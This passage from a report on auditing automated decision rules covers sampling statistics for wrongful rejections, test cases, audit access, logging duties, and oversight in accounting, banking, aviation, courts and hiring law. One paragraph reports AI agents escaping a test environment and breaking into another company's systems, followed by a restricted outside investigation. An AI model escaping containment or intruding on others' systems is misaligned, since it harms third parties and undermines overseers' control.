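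A clinical panel could review the same 113 rules with better judgement, but it would still need to examine cases to find out how many each rule gets wrong.

### Sampling rejected cases

In the lottery described earlier, officials examined 400 of the agency's 20,000 closed claims and found 60 valid. This gives an estimate of 15%, or 3,000 claims, but a different 400 would probably give a slightly different figure. If a share *p* of *n* sampled claims is valid, the usual 95% interval is

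*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.15 ± 1.96 √(0.15 × 0.85/400) = 0.15 ± 0.035.

If auditors drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated from them would contain the true share. Here the interval runs from about 11.5% to 18.5%, which is about 2,300 to 3,700 valid claims. Even 2,300 would be 2.9% of all valid claims, so the auditor can report with some confidence that the rule breaks the 2% limit.

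The limit allows 1,551 wrongful rejections, or 7.8% of closed claims. By the same formula, 22 or fewer valid claims in the sample would put the whole interval below the limit, and 44 or more would put it above. For any number in between, the auditor should report that the result is uncertain or draw a larger sample. The 15 doubtful files discussed earlier could move the count from 25 to 40, but the result would be uncertain throughout that range. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many claims.

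Finding no valid claims in a random sample of 400 closed claims wouldn't prove that the rule had closed none. If a share *p* of all closed claims is valid, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.75%, so the auditor could rule out any higher share with 95% confidence. Up to about 150 of the 20,000 closed claims could still be valid. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same limit. After *n* cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

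An overall figure can also hide a group that the rule treats badly. Suppose refugees make 5% of the closed claims, or 1,000. Only about 20 of these would be in a sample of 400. If three of the 20 were valid, the formula above would give an interval from −0.6% to 30.6%, and a negative share is impossible. The kidney researchers used the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

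The 95% confidence interval (*z* = 1.96) runs from 5% to 36%, so the rule might have wrongly closed anywhere from about 50 to 360 refugees' claims in this group. Even if none of the 20 sampled claims had been valid, the auditor couldn't have ruled out almost 140 wrongful rejections.

She therefore needs a separate, larger sample of refugees' claims. Since there are only 1,000, she can get the same precision as 400 claims from a very large group by examining

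400 / (1 + 399/1,000) = 286.

This adjustment is called the finite population correction, and American rules for reviewing Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, have also allowed it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a state's first sample had 504 active cases and 204 negative cases, which were people the state had refused or cut off. States with fewer than 10,000 cases of either kind could ask to review a smaller number. For the same error rate, the margin of error would be about 1.6 times as wide for the negative cases as for the active ones, so states measured wrongful refusals less precisely than wrongful payments.

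The auditor should also name the groups in advance. If she tests 20 groups that the rule treats equally, with a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The Medicare inspectors' work shows why a random sample is better than counting appeals: only the sample includes people regardless of whether they appealed. In 2018, insurers refused 1.5 million requests for approval and reversed 86,193 refusals on appeal, which might suggest an error rate of about 6%. Between 2014 and 2016, they reversed about 75% of the refusals that people appealed. The random sample, from 2019, gave an estimated error rate of 13%. The three figures cover different periods and decisions.

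According to Common Dreams (2022), the insurers refused 12,273 requests during the week the inspectors studied, so 13% would be about 1,600 requests. A legal commentary co-written by Arushi Pandya reports that the inspectors had 247 refused requests and 183 refused payments left after excluding ineligible cases. An auditor should disclose such exclusions, since leaving out 67 of 250 payment cases could affect the results if those cases differed from the rest.

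### Restoring excluded evidence

A sample of closed claims tests only the admission rule. To test an evidence rule, the auditor can restore discarded documents and have someone else decide the case again. Medicaid's rules, in the eCFR, require states to keep reviewers functionally and physically separate from the staff who determine eligibility.

Suppose the auditor takes 400 of the 4,000 admitted claims that officials judged invalid. She randomly selects half of the 400 and restores every document the software discarded from them, then gives all 400 to officials who haven't seen them. They approve 30 of the 200 restored claims. They also approve 10 of the 200 unrestored ones, because officials don't always agree about the same file.

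The restored evidence accounts for about 20 of the 30 approvals, or 10% of the 200 restored claims. At that rate, the evidence rule would have caused about 400 wrongful refusals across all 4,000 claims, with a 95% interval of roughly 170 to 630. Without the unrestored claims for comparison, the auditor would have estimated 600. She can then restore one type of document at a time to find out which omission causes the most wrongful refusals.

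In the Medicare audit, insurers had refused some requests for lack of documentation, but the inspectors found enough documentation in the medical records the insurers already held.

The agency may object to the time needed to decide cases again. If each takes 45 minutes, 400 claims would take 300 hours, or about eight weeks of one official's time. That adds only 0.5% to the 80,000 claims that officials already examine, although restoring documents would take further work.

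Privacy is a more serious problem. The auditor would see personal records of people who never agreed to share them, and the agency would have to keep documents it might otherwise delete. Removing names won't always help, because testing a rule about surnames requires the surnames. A partial solution is to select the sample as soon as claims close and keep the discarded documents only for the sampled claims. An outside body should select the sample without telling the officials, who might otherwise take more care with those files.

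### Submitting constructed test cases

A random sample is good at finding common errors but may miss rare ones. The auditor can look for these with invented claims whose correct outcomes she knows. For example, she could submit two claims that are identical except that one claimant's surname has changed through marriage. If the software closes only that claim, she has shown that the rule treats the name change as a reason to close it, but not how many real people this affects.

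The auditor should work out the correct outcome of each test case from the statute, because the agency's manual may contain the same mistakes as its software. In Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, a test using a fictional job seeker with a strong case for leniency could have exposed the fault as soon as the law changed in April 2022.

Using test cases from more than one source also helps. In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) tested his own prototype for governing AI agents on two public collections of policies. On the first, the prototype agreed with the published verdicts in all 42 cases he could express in its rule language, although that language covered only 28 of the collection's 49 policies. The second collection, from a very different field, exposed three defects. One, which the first collection had not revealed, was an assumption that the system should allow anything no rule forbids.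 This would have reversed every policy about who has permission to do what.

An agency that recognises invented claims could treat them more generously than real ones. The auditor therefore needs legal authority to mix them in with ordinary claims, and a way to withdraw the invented ones before the agency pays them.

### What different levels of access reveal

An auditor who submits test cases needs to see only the system's outputs. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* calls this black-box access. With white-box access, she can also look inside the model, and with outside-the-box access she may see code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results. For a gatekeeping rule, it helps to compare what she can learn from the outputs, from the rule's text and from full records.

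| What the auditor has | What she can learn | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs alone | How the system treats the claims she submits | Which rule closed a claim, or whether real claimants get the same treatment |
| Outputs and rule text | Where a rule conflicts with the law, including in cases she didn't think to test | Whether the software follows the text, and how many people each rule affects |
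| Full records as well | Which rule closed each claim, on what evidence, and which claims to sample from | Whether a closed claim was valid, until someone examines it |

Goyal and colleagues measured how much access matters for different questions. In one experiment, auditing programs estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, which can be at most 1. Access to the model's inner workings reduced the programs' error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger set of queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest programs.

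In another experiment, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A program that received only yes-or-no answers detected this no better than chance, however many queries it made. When the program had full access to the model's internals, its chance of ranking a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one rose from 50% to nearly 70% on average.

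Those models were small and artificial, so their exact figures won't apply to a benefits system. But the difficulty is general, because a bare "yes" or "no" doesn't show which case or rule produced it. If the agency applied a more lenient rule to the auditor's test claims than to the public's, she couldn't tell from the outputs.

Outside researchers often have only limited access to a model, while internal teams may see everything inside it, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). Access can be narrow even after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could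 also remove any non-public information from their report.

More access to internal evidence doesn't guarantee a better audit, because the report may rely on evidence from the wrong case. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) examines this risk. In a benefits audit, someone should check that each quoted record belongs to the claim being discussed.

### What the agency must log

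To check whether a system followed a rule, an auditor needs records that contain certain fields. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if even one of those fields is missing from every relevant record, the auditor can't tell from the records whether the system complied, however many records there are.

Suppose the benefits agency must wait 14 days after requesting a missing document before it closes a claim. Its log shows when each claim closed but not when the agency requested the document. The auditor then can't check this rule for a single claim, although adding one date to the log would have made it possible. To avoid such gaps, the agency should record at least:

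- every claim as the claimant submitted it, including incomplete forms;
- each document the software used or discarded, with the reason;
- the version of the rules, the match score and the threshold at the time;
- which rule closed the claim, when, and after what earlier steps;
- any member of staff who approved or changed the outcome.

The agency usually can't repair the log later. Nian and colleagues point out that no analysis can recover a field that left no trace. A digital signature added afterwards can't prove that nobody changed the record before it was signed.

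A system can keep good records without slowing down much. Nian and colleagues report that a tool for AI agents took a median of 8.3 milliseconds to check an action and write a signed record. Some of these researchers had helped develop the tool, and the figure doesn't include the time needed to store sensitive records safely.

Chernov compared a full record of each decision, including the options his system rejected, with a log that recorded only whether each request was admissible. The full record contained enough information to answer all six of his audit questions, while the simpler log contained enough to answer two. He wrote the questions and designed the full record, so its perfect score means little, but the simpler log's low score is a useful warning that recording only admissibility can leave audit questions unanswered.

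### Reporting the result and testing again

The auditor's report should give her estimate with its interval, the cases she excluded, and any access the agency refused. It should also explain what caused the errors so that the agency can fix them. In the Medicare sample, most wrongful payment refusals came from human error, such as overlooking a document, or from systems programmed or updated incorrectly. The agency that runs Medicare accepted all three of the inspectors' recommendations, including one to update its own audits to address problems such as the insurers' clinical criteria.

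A result can become outdated when the agency changes its rules, software or data sources, or when the law or the claimants change. The agency can rerun the constructed test cases with little effort before each software release. A new random sample takes longer, so the agency needs to know how long it can rely on the last one.

In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proposes a framework that withdraws automation when audit evidence is too scarce or too old. A model scores each transaction for fraud. The system can automatically approve low scores and block high ones, while analysts review the rest. Analysts also check a random share of all transactions, and their findings arrive after a delay. The system may act automatically on a range of scores only if

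*U* + *L* × *a* ≤ α.

*U* is a cautious upper estimate of the error rate from the audits, *a* is the audits' average age, *L* is the fastest that the error rate is assumed to rise, and α is the highest acceptable error rate. Fewer audits make *U* larger, and older audits make *L* × *a* larger. If *U* + *L* × *a* exceeds α, analysts take over those transactions.

In one example, 6,643 audits of low-scoring transactions had found 85 frauds, or 1.28%. *U* was 1.906% and the limit was 2%, so the system could approve such transactions automatically if the error rate was not rising. But the audits were 15 days old on average, and *U* was only 0.094 percentage points below the limit. If *L* were more than about 0.006 points a day, the system would have to stop automatically approving transactions in that range, though a narrower range might still qualify.

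Deng tested the framework by simulating audits on three sets of past transactions. When *L* was zero, the system handled 84%, 67% and 81% of transactions automatically. When *L* was 2.5% of the limit per period, these figures fell to 5%, 5% and 60%. In two of the three datasets, the evidence never justified automatic blocking. These results should concern an agency that closes claims automatically without having audited any.

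The results also partly answer the objection that auditing takes too much human work. For online payments, raising the random audit rate from 5% to 10% reduced the total share of transactions that people had to review from 27.0% to 23.2%, because the extra evidence let the system handle more by itself. At a 30% audit rate, however, the total rose to 37.6%.

The main difficulty is choosing *L*, the assumed limit on how fast the error rate can change. Deng proves that past audits can't guarantee anything about the current error rate without such a limit. If *L* is set too low, the safeguard can fail. In one set of simulations, setting *L* at half its true value led the framework to authorise unsafe automation up to 61% of the time.

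A separate test on synthetic bank account applications also failed. Deng had required the system to send every case to a person once *L* reached 10% of the limit per month, but it kept handling 99% of cases automatically. An organisation therefore can't assume that the same value of *L* will trigger a return to human review in every system.

The benefits agency could stop the software from closing poorly matched claims whenever the latest sample of closed claims was too small or too old. Officials would examine those claims until the auditor had new results.

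## Independent review in accounting, banking, aviation and the courts

Accountants, banks, aircraft regulators and judges had ways of checking gatekeepers long before anyone audited an automated decision system. Useful questions about each field are who writes the rule, who checks it, whether the check covers the rule's adequacy as well as compliance with it, and what happened when the check failed.

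| Field | Who writes the rule | Who checks it | Does the check cover adequacy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts (US) | Management | An outside audit firm, at larger companies | Yes, for errors in the accounts |
| Bank models (US) | The bank | Other bank staff or consultants | Yes, mainly for the bank's own losses |
| Aircraft software | The manufacturer | Colleagues of the developers, and the regulator or people acting for it | Yes, in a separate safety assessment |
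| Expert evidence (US) | Committees of judges and lawyers, the Supreme Court and Congress | Appeal courts | Only partly, because appeals mostly concern how a judge applied the rule |
| Computer evidence (England) | Parliament and the courts | The defence, if it can point to a fault | Rarely |

### Company accounts

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 of the Act covers internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors and fraud in its accounts. Management designs the controls, assesses them every year and publishes its conclusion. An outside audit firm must then give its own opinion on the controls. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted smaller listed companies from the requirement for an outside opinion, so their investors have to rely on management's assessment of the controls.

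Audit firms follow the standard AS 2201, which separates a control's design from its operation. Suppose a company requires a manager to approve any payment above $10,000. If the manager approves payments without checking them, the control fails in operation. If an employee can avoid the control by splitting an $18,000 invoice into two payments, the design is deficient, because money can go missing even when everyone follows the rule. The auditor tests both design and operation, using a published framework for internal controls, and must report a "material weakness" if there is a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts would get past the controls.

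This check tests whether controls are adequate, but only for keeping the accounts accurate. Even if section 404 applied to the benefits agency, an auditor could approve its controls while its admission rule closed 3,000 valid claims. The accounts would correctly show that the agency paid nothing on those claims.

Some evidence indicates that outside auditors find weaknesses that management missed. *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (Bedard and Graham, 2011) reports that auditors had detected about three quarters of the deficiencies companies had not yet fixed. That figure probably overstates the auditors' share, since it leaves out anything management found early and repaired. Management also tended to rate deficiencies as less serious than the auditors did.

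Auditors and managers can also both miss a weakness or keep quiet about it. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that had to correct their accounts because of weak controls. Only a minority had disclosed the weakness while the accounts were wrong.

An audit firm that misses a fraud can pay heavily for it. Colonial Bank in Alabama collapsed in 2009 after a long fraud involving one of its largest customers. A federal judge found in 2017 that the bank's auditor, PwC, had been negligent, and PwC later paid $335 million to settle the case.

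### Bank models

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much risk to take. In 2011, American supervisors issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how banks should check these models. They asked for validation by people who could work for the bank but had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in the result. They also asked for "effective challenge", which requires reviewers with enough expertise to find faults and enough influence to get them fixed.

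JPMorgan had model reviewers when its investment office lost more than $6 billion in 2012. The office had been exceeding its risk limit, which worked as an admission rule for new trades. It developed a new model that roughly halved the estimated risk and brought the office back under the limit, and the reviewers approved the model. The bank's investigation later concluded that the reviewers had not been rigorous enough and had relied largely on test results from the investment office.

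The investigation also found an error in a spreadsheet that fed the model. To measure how far a rate had moved, the spreadsheet divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 4% to 6%, the correct answer was 2/5 = 40%, but the spreadsheet gave 2/10 = 20%. The error halved every result, so a reviewer who repeated the calculation independently could have caught it.

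On 17 April 2026, supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and still calls for reviewers to have "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", but it adds that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises its reviewers. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

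The new guidance leaves out many gatekeeping rules. Its definition of a model excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A lender's rule rejecting anyone with less than two years at their current address could therefore fall outside the guidance if the lender had never collected evidence for it. Yet such a rule arguably needs checking more than one based on data.

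The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, although it tells banks to find suitable controls for them. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, the supervisors plan to ask for information about these systems. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the supervisors also withdrew their 1997 instructions on examining credit-scoring models.

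The Federal Reserve recommends comparing the predictions of models covered by its guidance with actual outcomes. This is difficult for rejected loan applicants, who never had a chance to repay.

The guidance also defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, which may not include much of the harm to a rejected applicant. Suppose a lender earns $300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $5,000 on one that defaults. If *p* is the chance of default, lending is profitable only when

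300(1 − *p*) > 5,000*p*,

which means that *p* must be below about 5.7%. The lender would reject someone with a 6% chance of default, although 94% of such people would repay. A validator could reasonably call this rule adequate for the bank, but a regulator concerned with access to credit might disagree.

### Aircraft software

Aviation has stricter rules for software. Manufacturers generally follow DO-178C, an industry standard that American and European regulators accept. At its most demanding level, engineers must trace every requirement forward to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement (Zietsman, 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*). Code without a requirement counts as a fault even if it works.

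The standard also covers the quality of the evidence, not only whether it exists. At the most demanding level, 30 of the 71 objectives require an independent check, compared with two of 26 at the least demanding level that has any objectives. But an independent checker only has to be someone other than the developer, and can be a colleague.

DO-178C mainly covers whether software meets its requirements. A separate safety assessment of the aircraft must establish whether those requirements are safe, and that assessment failed for the Boeing 737 MAX.

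The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if the wing met the air at too steep an angle. Two sensors measured this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. In this report's terms, its evidence rule ignored half the available evidence. On flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, the sensor in use gave false readings. MCAS did what its requirements specified and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

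Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", below the two most serious categories, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not properly considered how pilots would react to several alarms at once. The rating worked much like an admission rule, because a more serious rating would have required a more demanding analysis of the design.

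The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to check Boeing's work but had delegated much of the job to Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. A panel of regulators from ten jurisdictions reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on those employees. A committee of the House of Representatives reached similar conclusions in 2020, and in 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

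Delegation is hard to avoid because a regulator would need thousands more engineers to do all the work itself, and Boeing's staff know the aircraft best. Congress therefore kept delegation but changed the rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the employees who act for it at large manufacturers, and managers who interfere with them can face penalties. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before delegating certain decisions on critical design features.

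In 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. That September, it again allowed Boeing to issue final safety certificates for some individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and does not activate if their readings differ by too much.

Under DO-330, a related aviation standard, a software tool that engineers rely on for certification can lose its approval when the conditions of its use change. According to Zietsman, the tool keeps its approval only if the company shows that the new conditions are equivalent. A similar rule would have helped with Britain's child benefit suspensions, because HMRC would have had to show that its pilot results still applied after it dropped the employment check.

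### Judges and expert witnesses

American judges apply gatekeeping rules themselves. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to make sure that scientific evidence was reliable before a jury heard it. Judges can consider whether anyone has tested the method behind the evidence, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether experts generally accept it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably.

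Judges usually explain these rulings in public, and the losing side can appeal. A party can also put the substance of excluded evidence on record, so the appeal court knows what the jury didn't hear. This is much better than how the benefits agency's software works, since it may discard a document without leaving a record.

However, appeal courts give trial judges a lot of freedom on such rulings, and each appeal, like a benefits appeal, deals with only one case. The federal committee that drafts evidence rules reads many cases, so it is better placed to notice a general problem. For example, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) recalls that many courts had let juries decide whether expert evidence met the requirements of Rule 702, when the judge should have decided that first. A 2023 amendment made the judge's duty explicit.

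Unreliable evidence can still get past judges for many years. FBI examiners testified for decades that hairs from crime scenes matched defendants. In 2015, a review by the government and defence organisations found that examiners had made scientifically invalid statements in 257 of 268 trials where their testimony helped the prosecution. Most of these trials predated the current version of Rule 702. The reviewers could find the errors because the courts had kept transcripts.

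### Evidence from AI without an expert

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on an AI system, but it is less clear what happens when no expert testifies. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system but has no idea how it works. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, writes in an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

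The committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the rule, machine-generated evidence would have to meet the same reliability tests as expert testimony if it would count as expert opinion coming from a person. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Department of Justice opposed, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some lawyers then objected that the proposal could make it harder to use ordinary location data and security footage. Others worried that only wealthy parties could afford the necessary experts.

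In May 2026, the committee rewrote the proposal to cover only AI. The new draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system works, but a judge could exceptionally accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The explanatory note would also have judges consider several questions that an auditor of gatekeeping rules would ask:

- whether the training data represent the people in the case;
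- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the result;
- whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system;
- whether the opposing party and independent evaluators can get access to it.

The committee did not recommend the rule for adoption, and its future looks doubtful. An analyst in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Outside experts who spoke to the committee on 15 October 2026 struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

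Some commentators told the committee that there was no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that AI evidence was already reaching criminal courts without experts. A lack of reported cases is a weak reason to wait, because a court may never rule on unreliable AI evidence if the defence doesn't know enough to object.

### England's presumption and the Horizon convictions

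English criminal courts start from the opposite assumption, that a computer was working properly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that previously, under a 1984 law, prosecutors who relied on a computer document had to show that the computer was working properly or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repeal, reasoning that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or came from data entered incorrectly.

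Since 2000, the courts have presumed that a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence that it may not have. If the defence produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the computer was reliable. The presumption saves time in routine cases, where nobody seriously doubts the computer, but it is unfair when the organisation that runs the computer has all the information that could raise a doubt.

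The Post Office's Horizon accounting software, supplied by Fujitsu, made it look as if money was missing from local branches. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran those branches were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, so it was the alleged victim, the prosecutor and the operator of the system that supplied the evidence.

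The accused could see that their accounts didn't balance, but not why. Many had no practical way to show that Horizon might be faulty, while the Post Office held records of problems with it. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021 after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew. An Act of Parliament quashed most of the others on 24 May 2024.

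By 30 September 2026, more than 14,000 people had received about £1.73 billion in compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Criminal responsibility is taking longer to establish. Police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution when Computer Weekly published *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*.

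The number of convictions could have prompted questions much earlier. Mayer Brown compares the 900 convictions with only 90 in the previous 11 years, and most of those 90 came after Horizon first went into use in 1996. The rate rose from about eight a year to about 56. The Post Office could have argued that better software was catching more thieves, and the numbers alone couldn't have disproved that. But an independent auditor could have traced a random sample of the shortfalls back through each branch's transactions.

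Returning to the 1984 law might not have been enough either, because it generally let prosecutors rely on a certificate from someone responsible for running the computer. For Horizon, that would have meant trusting the Post Office or its supplier.

The government asked for evidence on reform in January 2025. The Ministry of Justice suggested changing the rules for evidence that software generates, such as accounts from a system like Horizon, but not for material that a device merely records. It put text messages and breathalyser readings in the second category, which is debatable for breathalysers because they use software to work out their results.

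In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the legal presumption on computer evidence and requiring prosecutors to show that their hardware and software are reliable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). That month, the minister Lord Stockwood said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

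Reform would be worthwhile, but it would need money as well as new wording. A defendant who gains the right to examine a complex accounting system still needs someone who can understand it. The academic project Probable Futures warned in its response to the government that the necessary expertise and training for judges can be expensive.

### What automated decision systems lack

People who propose auditing automated decision systems often point to these older fields, which have agreed standards, visible failures and auditors who can be held liable for bad work. Automated decision systems mostly lack all three, but the comparison is stronger for some of these than for others.

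Standards are probably the easiest to supply. AS 2201 specifies what an auditor must test and report, and DO-178C does the same for a software engineer. Most auditors of gatekeeping rules have no standard this specific. But the benefits agency already has part of one, because a statute determines who is entitled to benefits. An employer's résumé filter is harder to judge, since no law defines the best applicant.

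Older fields also struggle to apply their standards to AI. Zietsman reports that aviation regulators found the software standard DO-178C does not fit machine learning, because engineers can't trace a trained model's behaviour to requirements as they can with ordinary code. Engineers can still trace a fixed threshold, so a reviewer could apply aviation's methods to the agency's rule for closing claims even if a trained model produced the match score.

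Reviewers' liability for mistakes varies across these fields. PwC paid for its failure at Colonial, but a bank's internal validators don't normally pay for the bank's losses, and judges can't be sued over their rulings. Courts rely on public reasons and appeals instead. A firm that audits an automated system may owe a duty only to the organisation that hired it, and the people the system turned away may never know about the audit. If the firm faces no penalty for a careless report, it has less reason to spend money on a thorough audit. The Gujarat trial suggests that random back-checks and better pay can improve auditors' honesty without lawsuits.

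Courts also normally have two opposing sides, each with a reason to look for faults in the other's evidence. Neither standards nor liability would give the benefits agency this advantage. A claimant usually deals with the software alone and may not know which document it did not use.

Even courts could lose some of this advantage. In England, prosecutors must disclose material that might help the defence. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* describes government plans, announced in 2026, for police to use AI to review and summarise this material. An average fraud case contains more than four million documents, so officers need help, but the software would partly determine what the defence sees. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* warns that a system told to look for knowledge of a fraud may find documents containing words like "scheme" and miss an ordinary-looking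 email that helps the accused. The defence can't object to the omission of an email it doesn't know exists. A second reviewer could reduce this risk by reading a random sample of the documents the software set aside.

The visibility of failures in aviation and banking is the feature hardest to reproduce in automated decision systems. Investigators always learn about an airliner crash, and a bank eventually notices that billions of dollars are missing. Both events harm the company that made the mistake, which gives it a strong reason to prevent another. By contrast, a benefits agency saves money when it wrongly closes a claim, and its records show nothing unusual.

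Failures in the older fields can also go unnoticed. The Horizon convictions were public, yet the courts kept convicting people for more than 15 years. But someone could have counted the convictions in court records and asked why there were so many.

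## What the law requires of outside reviewers

Several recent laws require reviews of automated systems, but most let the organisation review itself or limit the outside reviewer to a narrow question. Some of the laws cover decisions about individuals, such as job applicants and benefit claimants. Others cover developers' safety rules for releasing the most powerful AI models.

| Law | Who must undergo review | Reviewer | Standard | Does the review reach the rule's adequacy? |
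|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 (since July 2023) | Employers that use certain hiring or promotion tools | An independent auditor, every year | No pass mark; the auditor compares results by sex and race | Only differences between groups |
| EU AI Act: hiring, credit and benefits systems (from December 2027) | The system's provider | The provider itself | The Act's requirements on risk, data, accuracy and oversight | Yes, but the provider is the judge |
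| EU AI Act: biometric systems (from December 2027) | The system's provider | An outside body, or the provider if it has followed recognised standards | The same requirements | Yes |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large online platforms and search engines | An independent auditor, every year | The Act's duties, including effective action against serious risks | Yes, for those risks |
| EU data protection law | Organisations that make automated decisions, or scores on which others rely heavily | No routine reviewer, but the person affected can demand an explanation | The rights of that person | Mostly through single cases |
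| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments, for systems of at least moderate impact | One or more experts | No pass mark | If the expert chooses to raise it |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The largest AI developers | An independent third party, every year | The developer's own safety framework | Mostly not |
| California, SB 813 (bill, as introduced in 2025) | AI developers that volunteer | A private body approved by the state | That body's own plan | Yes |
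| California, AB 1405 (bill, as introduced in 2025) | AI auditors | The state, through a register | Rules for auditors | No |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies, voluntarily | An outside auditor | No legally binding standard | Nothing guarantees it |

### New York City's hiring law

Researchers have studied New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* more closely than any other law in the table. Since July 2023, employers in the city have needed a "bias audit" from an independent auditor before they can use an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must repeat the audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool.

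The law covers a tool only if the tool largely determines the employer's choice. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. The same résumé filter could therefore need an audit at one employer but not at another.

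Simple rules can be exempt from audit. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, point out that the law leaves out models whose weights a person set by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate. An employer that automatically rejected anyone with a one-year gap in employment would probably not need an audit, although the rule could turn away many parents who had taken time off to raise children.

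### How the impact ratio works

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires auditors to calculate a selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. They then compare each group with the one that did best:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

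Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a filter sends 100 of the men and 35 of the women to the next stage. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7.

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is only a guideline, and a low ratio can have an innocent explanation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer in the example could publish its 0.7 and keep using the filter, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

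### What the ratio leaves unexamined

An impact ratio doesn't measure whether the filter picks good candidates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 people in each group would do the job well. The filter advances 50 men and 50 women, but only 10 of each would do well. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, yet the filter has turned away 60 of the 80 good candidates. Choosing half the applicants at random would have turned away about 40 of them.

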